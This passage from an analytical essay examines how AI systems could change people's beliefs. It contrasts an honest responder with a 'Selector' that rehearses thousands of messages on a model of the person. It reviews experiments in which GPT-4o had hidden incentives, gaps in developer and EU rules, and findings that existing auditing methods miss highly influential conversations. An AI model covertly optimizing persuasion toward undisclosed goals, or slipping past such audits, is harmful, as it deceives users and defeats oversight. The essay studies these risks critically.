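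Checking the persuader's claims would also become harder. People could still look up a date or a quotation, but they could not easily assess an argument that draws on hundreds of documents or on statistics they have never studied. They could ask another AI to check it, much as people on X ask Grok about posts. This could work well if the second AI is independent of the first and nearly as capable.

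The last defense, that most people kept their belief, would fail by definition. A weak effect counts in the method's favor, even when the aim is to correct false beliefs, because it limits the damage when the persuader is wrong. Suppose a million believers talk to a model that argues against every theory and is equally persuasive whether the theory is true or false. About 2% of them hold a true one, roughly the share in the bunking experiments. If the model persuades a quarter of the believers, 245,000 people give up a false belief and 5,000 give up a true one. If it persuades 95%, 931,000 give up a false belief and 19,000 give up a true one. The ratio of good results to bad is 49 to 1 in both cases, but the number of people who still believe a true theory falls from 15,000 to 1,000, and those are the people most likely to keep looking for proof.

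Several of these defenses therefore depend on the persuader's limits. Without those limits, more would depend on the persuader's aims and how it chooses what to say.

### Two persuaders, one message

Ruth thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave. She receives a message explaining that a rod along the top held the flag out and that, with no air to slow it down, the flag kept swinging after the astronauts let go.

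Two hypothetical AI systems could, by coincidence, have sent this same message. One, the Answerer, read Ruth's reason and wrote a reply to it. The other, the Selector, wrote thousands of true messages about the moon landing, tested each one on a computer model of Ruth, and sent the one that the model predicted would lower her belief the most.

On theories of manipulation that consider only what happens to Ruth, the two cases are the same. The message engages her reasoning equally well in both, and on Tarsney's account it brings her closer to what she would believe with more information and time. Noggle considers the persuader's aim, but he need not distinguish the cases either if the persuader in each is trying to give her a true belief.

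On Klenk's account, the Answerer and the Selector clearly differ. The Answerer chose the message because it answered Ruth's reason. The Selector would have sent a moving story about an astronaut's widow if the model had predicted a larger effect, so it was indifferent to whether the message gave her a reason. Gorin would probably agree, since the Selector used a good reason only because it worked. The Selector also takes what Strawson called the objective attitude, because it treats Ruth's response as something to predict and produce.

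If manipulation is hidden influence, the answer depends on what Ruth knows. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as involving "covert optimization for an undisclosed objective." If the Selector told Ruth its goal and method, its influence would no longer be covert, though she might still object to it. The Answerer could also influence her covertly if it hid that it had been instructed to change her mind.

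How a persuader chooses a message affects what Ruth can conclude from finding it convincing, even if she would get the same true message either way. Suppose a randomly chosen true message against a theory has a 10% chance of convincing her if the theory is false, but only a 1% chance if it is true, because there are fewer good points to make against a true theory. She is therefore ten times as likely to be convinced by such a message if the theory is false, a likelihood ratio of 10.

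Now suppose the Selector has a perfect model of Ruth, and if it finds a message that will convince her, it sends it. The table shows how its chance of finding one grows with the number of messages it tries.

| Messages tried | Chance if the theory is false | Chance if the theory is true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 12 | 72% | 11% | 6.3 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 |
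| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

With 1,000 messages to try, the Selector can convince Ruth whether or not the theory is true. She can still judge the explanation about the rod on its merits, but she can no longer infer anything about the strength of the case from having changed her mind. The example is extreme because it assumes a perfect model and messages that succeed or fail independently of one another. But it shows why the method of selection matters even to someone who thinks only effects count.

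The distinction between the Selector and the Answerer is not sharp. A lawyer may try several opening statements on a practice jury and keep the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues built a modest Selector by having a second model choose among at least 12 draft replies. A developer can also select in advance, by training a model on the replies that changed people's minds. That model would look like the Answerer, since it would write only one reply to Ruth. An auditor could tell them apart only by knowing how the developer had trained the model.

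### How well can AI predict a change of mind?

The Selector is dangerous only if its model of Ruth is good. Shen and colleagues tested how well existing models predict changes in belief. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain chose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. In some conversations GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as serving a company's commercial interests) or meant to benefit people. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then asked four models to predict the second rating from the transcript and the first rating.

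The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The best predictor, GPT-4o, had a typical error of 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so someone who predicted the average change for everybody would have done only slightly worse. Information about people's demographics and personality clearly helped only one of the four models.

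These results probably overstate what a Selector built on the same models could do. The models were given the whole conversation, including the participant's replies, and a participant who concedes a point reveals much of the outcome. The first rating also makes prediction easier, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise. A Selector would have to predict before sending anything and distinguish the effects of different messages on the same person. But these were fairly old models without special training for the task, and a company with records of millions of conversations could probably train a much better predictor.

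*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's beliefs during the conversation. GPT-5 argued against their position on claims such as "Social media are making people stupid," and they rated the claim again after each of its messages. About half changed their ratings by an average of only 4 points. The others changed theirs by an average of 44, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. These may not be two kinds of people, since sorting 84 participants into two groups by how their ratings changed will usually produce a high group and a low one. But the differences were large, and a persuader that could predict them could use those predictions to decide where to concentrate its efforts.

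Moore and colleagues found that messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller changes in people's views, both among 32 of their own participants and in data from the 750 debates they took from Salvi and colleagues. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people weren't simply deferring to experts, but nobody had randomized how much the messages relied on authority. GPT-5 also changed people's minds about personal decisions they had described, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. Tsai's worry about Claire's father applies much more directly to these conversations than to ones about the moon landing.

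Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person. For each claim, they drew up a network of related beliefs, usually three or four, and gave each belief a probability. A program split the persuader's message into points, adjusted the beliefs relevant to each point, and had a language model write a reply that reflected the updated beliefs. Another language model rated how human the conversations seemed. The simulated person scored 81 out of 100, real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person scored 65.

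The new simulator may behave like people in general, but it isn't yet a good model of a particular person such as Ruth. In a test with 76 people and a single claim, its average error was about 14 points. The ordinary language model's error was about 15 points, and using the answers of another participant with similar starting beliefs also gave an error of about 15.

A Selector could even become less persuasive by practicing on a bad simulator. The ordinary language models changed their ratings more when a persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 argued for or against it, so a system trained against them might learn to repeat itself.

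### Are newer models more persuasive?

There is less evidence on this than one would expect. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people, and beliefs moved almost exactly as much as with GPT-4o, just under 16 points in one direction or the other. Moore and colleagues compared five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but tested them only on simulated people. The ranking changed with the simulator, and on one simulator the persuader that merely repeated the claim came first.

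The 2026 experiment with elite debaters gives better evidence because it involved real people. Newer models lost their advantage once the researchers limited the length and speed of their replies, so a limit on message length should make today's models less persuasive. Such a limit would do little to restrain a system that had become very good at choosing a single short message.

### What do the current rules allow?

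OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In it, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. Under the heading "Don't have an agenda," the document forbids a model to steer users toward goals of its own, including by emphasizing some views and omitting others. A model may explain that no evidence supports a theory, but by default it should not "try to persuade the user."

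Users and developers can change that default. For example, a user can ask the model to change their mind about taxes, and a developer can instruct it to argue one side of a political question. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. So researchers could still run a debunking dialogue, but ChatGPT should not start one unprompted. This fits OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one it wants models to "pursue autonomously." According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in questions about conspiracy theories.

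Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model. It allows Claude to change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving good arguments, and appealing to emotions in ways that are "accurate and relevant." Claude may not exploit psychological weaknesses, or create false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis," which rules out paltering. Anthropic also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could have a large effect on society.

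These rules would allow Claude to present the evidence against a false theory and say that the theory is false, but not to argue sincerely that MK-Ultra never happened. Nor could it give a believer an insincere compliment, since Anthropic rules out even white lies. Businesses and developers who build on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives. Anthropic's example is debate practice, where users presumably know that they are getting one side. A debunking chatbot introduced as neutral is a harder case.

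Anthropic also proposes a test for manipulation. It is a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. This test works better against the Selector than a fact-check would, because Ruth might well be upset to learn that a system had rehearsed the conversation thousands of times on a copy of her. But the model has to apply the test to itself, and a very persuasive model might be able to describe its methods without upsetting anyone.

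In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, based on what a model is able to do, to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The threshold would not prevent a debunking dialogue with a less powerful model, but a model above it would need safeguards even if its first use was benign, because others could use the same ability to do harm.

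In the European Union, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques," but only if the techniques distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A debunking dialogue that uses accurate evidence is almost certainly legal. The ban applies to effects as well as aims, so good intentions would not be a defense if the other conditions were met.

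The table shows how each rule might apply to a much more persuasive system.

| Rule | What it would forbid or restrict | What it might still allow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | A model that decides for itself which beliefs to correct | A Selector that follows a developer's instructions, unless this counts as targeted or scaled manipulation |
| Anthropic's constitution | Persuasion that uses misleading emphasis or exploits weaknesses | Very effective persuasion with evidence, by methods that Claude would be willing to disclose |
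| Google DeepMind's threshold | Releasing the system without extra safeguards | Releasing it once the company judges the safeguards adequate |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm | Covert persuasion toward accurate beliefs, if it causes no significant harm |

None of these provisions limits how far an honest persuader may change people's beliefs, which seems reasonable, since such a limit would also count against good teachers. But the first two depend heavily on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers have not settled, and the last two depend heavily on predictions of harm. A Selector that sent only true messages against false theories might comply with most of the provisions.

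Published rules also don't guarantee behavior. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Anthropic does not allow developers to have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Yet in the bunking experiments, GPT-5.2 largely refused to promote conspiracy theories, but Claude Opus 4.6 did not.

### Better public reasoning, or a power nobody can audit?

A far more capable persuader could also do good. Anthropic wants AI to help people be "smarter and saner," and to see more truly "by their own lights." It notes that people already rely on doctors and encyclopedias whose claims they can't easily verify, and considers this healthy as long as their trust depends on how reliable the source is. An honest and very capable model could recognize the rare conspiracy theory that is true, give the best case on each side, and point out what another persuader had left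 out. A large effect on people's beliefs would then be good news. If such a model were forbidden to persuade anyone, advertisers, governments and people with less scrupulous models would still do so.

Skeptics worry that each benign use makes the next one easier to approve. Suppose a health agency uses a very persuasive model to correct myths about vaccines, and an independent review finds its claims accurate. The agency might next use the model to defend a disputed policy, and a drug company might use it to defend a product. Users would see the same courteous and accurate chatbot each time, but not the change in its instructions. OpenAI tells its models to keep such instructions private by default. It also tells them not to quietly follow instructions in a way that would mislead the user, except when the instructions are explicitly marked as confidential. An operator with something to hide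 could use that exception.

The developers also have their own interests. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticizes Anthropic for avoiding hard questions, such as what happens if Claude's expected loyalty to the company conflicts with its commitment to building trust in what AI tells people.

Auditors who only read the conversations could miss the ones that influence people most. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o apply four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to all their conversations. Scores for truthfulness, fairness and manipulative tactics had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was correlated with belief change, and the correlation was just 0.14. The methods may still be good at detecting manipulative language, which most of them were designed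 to do. But a regulator who used them would miss most of the highly influential conversations. Moore and colleagues' simulated people might eventually help auditors find such conversations, though the researchers warn that the same tool could help someone build a better manipulator.

The hopeful view depends on the model being honest, and the skeptical view depends on people being unable to tell whether it is, so they could both be right. A model's record of accuracy is some reassurance, but people can establish that record only on questions they can check. The liar in Gorin's example also gave two months of sound advice. The skeptical view therefore seems to me the better guide to what people should permit, even if the hopeful one turns out to be right about the models.

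Researchers could find out whether the danger is growing by repeating the bunking experiments with each new generation of models, using both true and false theories and requiring every claim to be accurate. They would track the likelihood ratio for a large change of mind, which was about 2.3 in the first bunking study. If the ratio rises as models improve, greater capability is helping people tell good arguments from bad ones. A fall toward 1 would mean that models are becoming able to convince people of anything, which would greatly weaken the case for letting them try.
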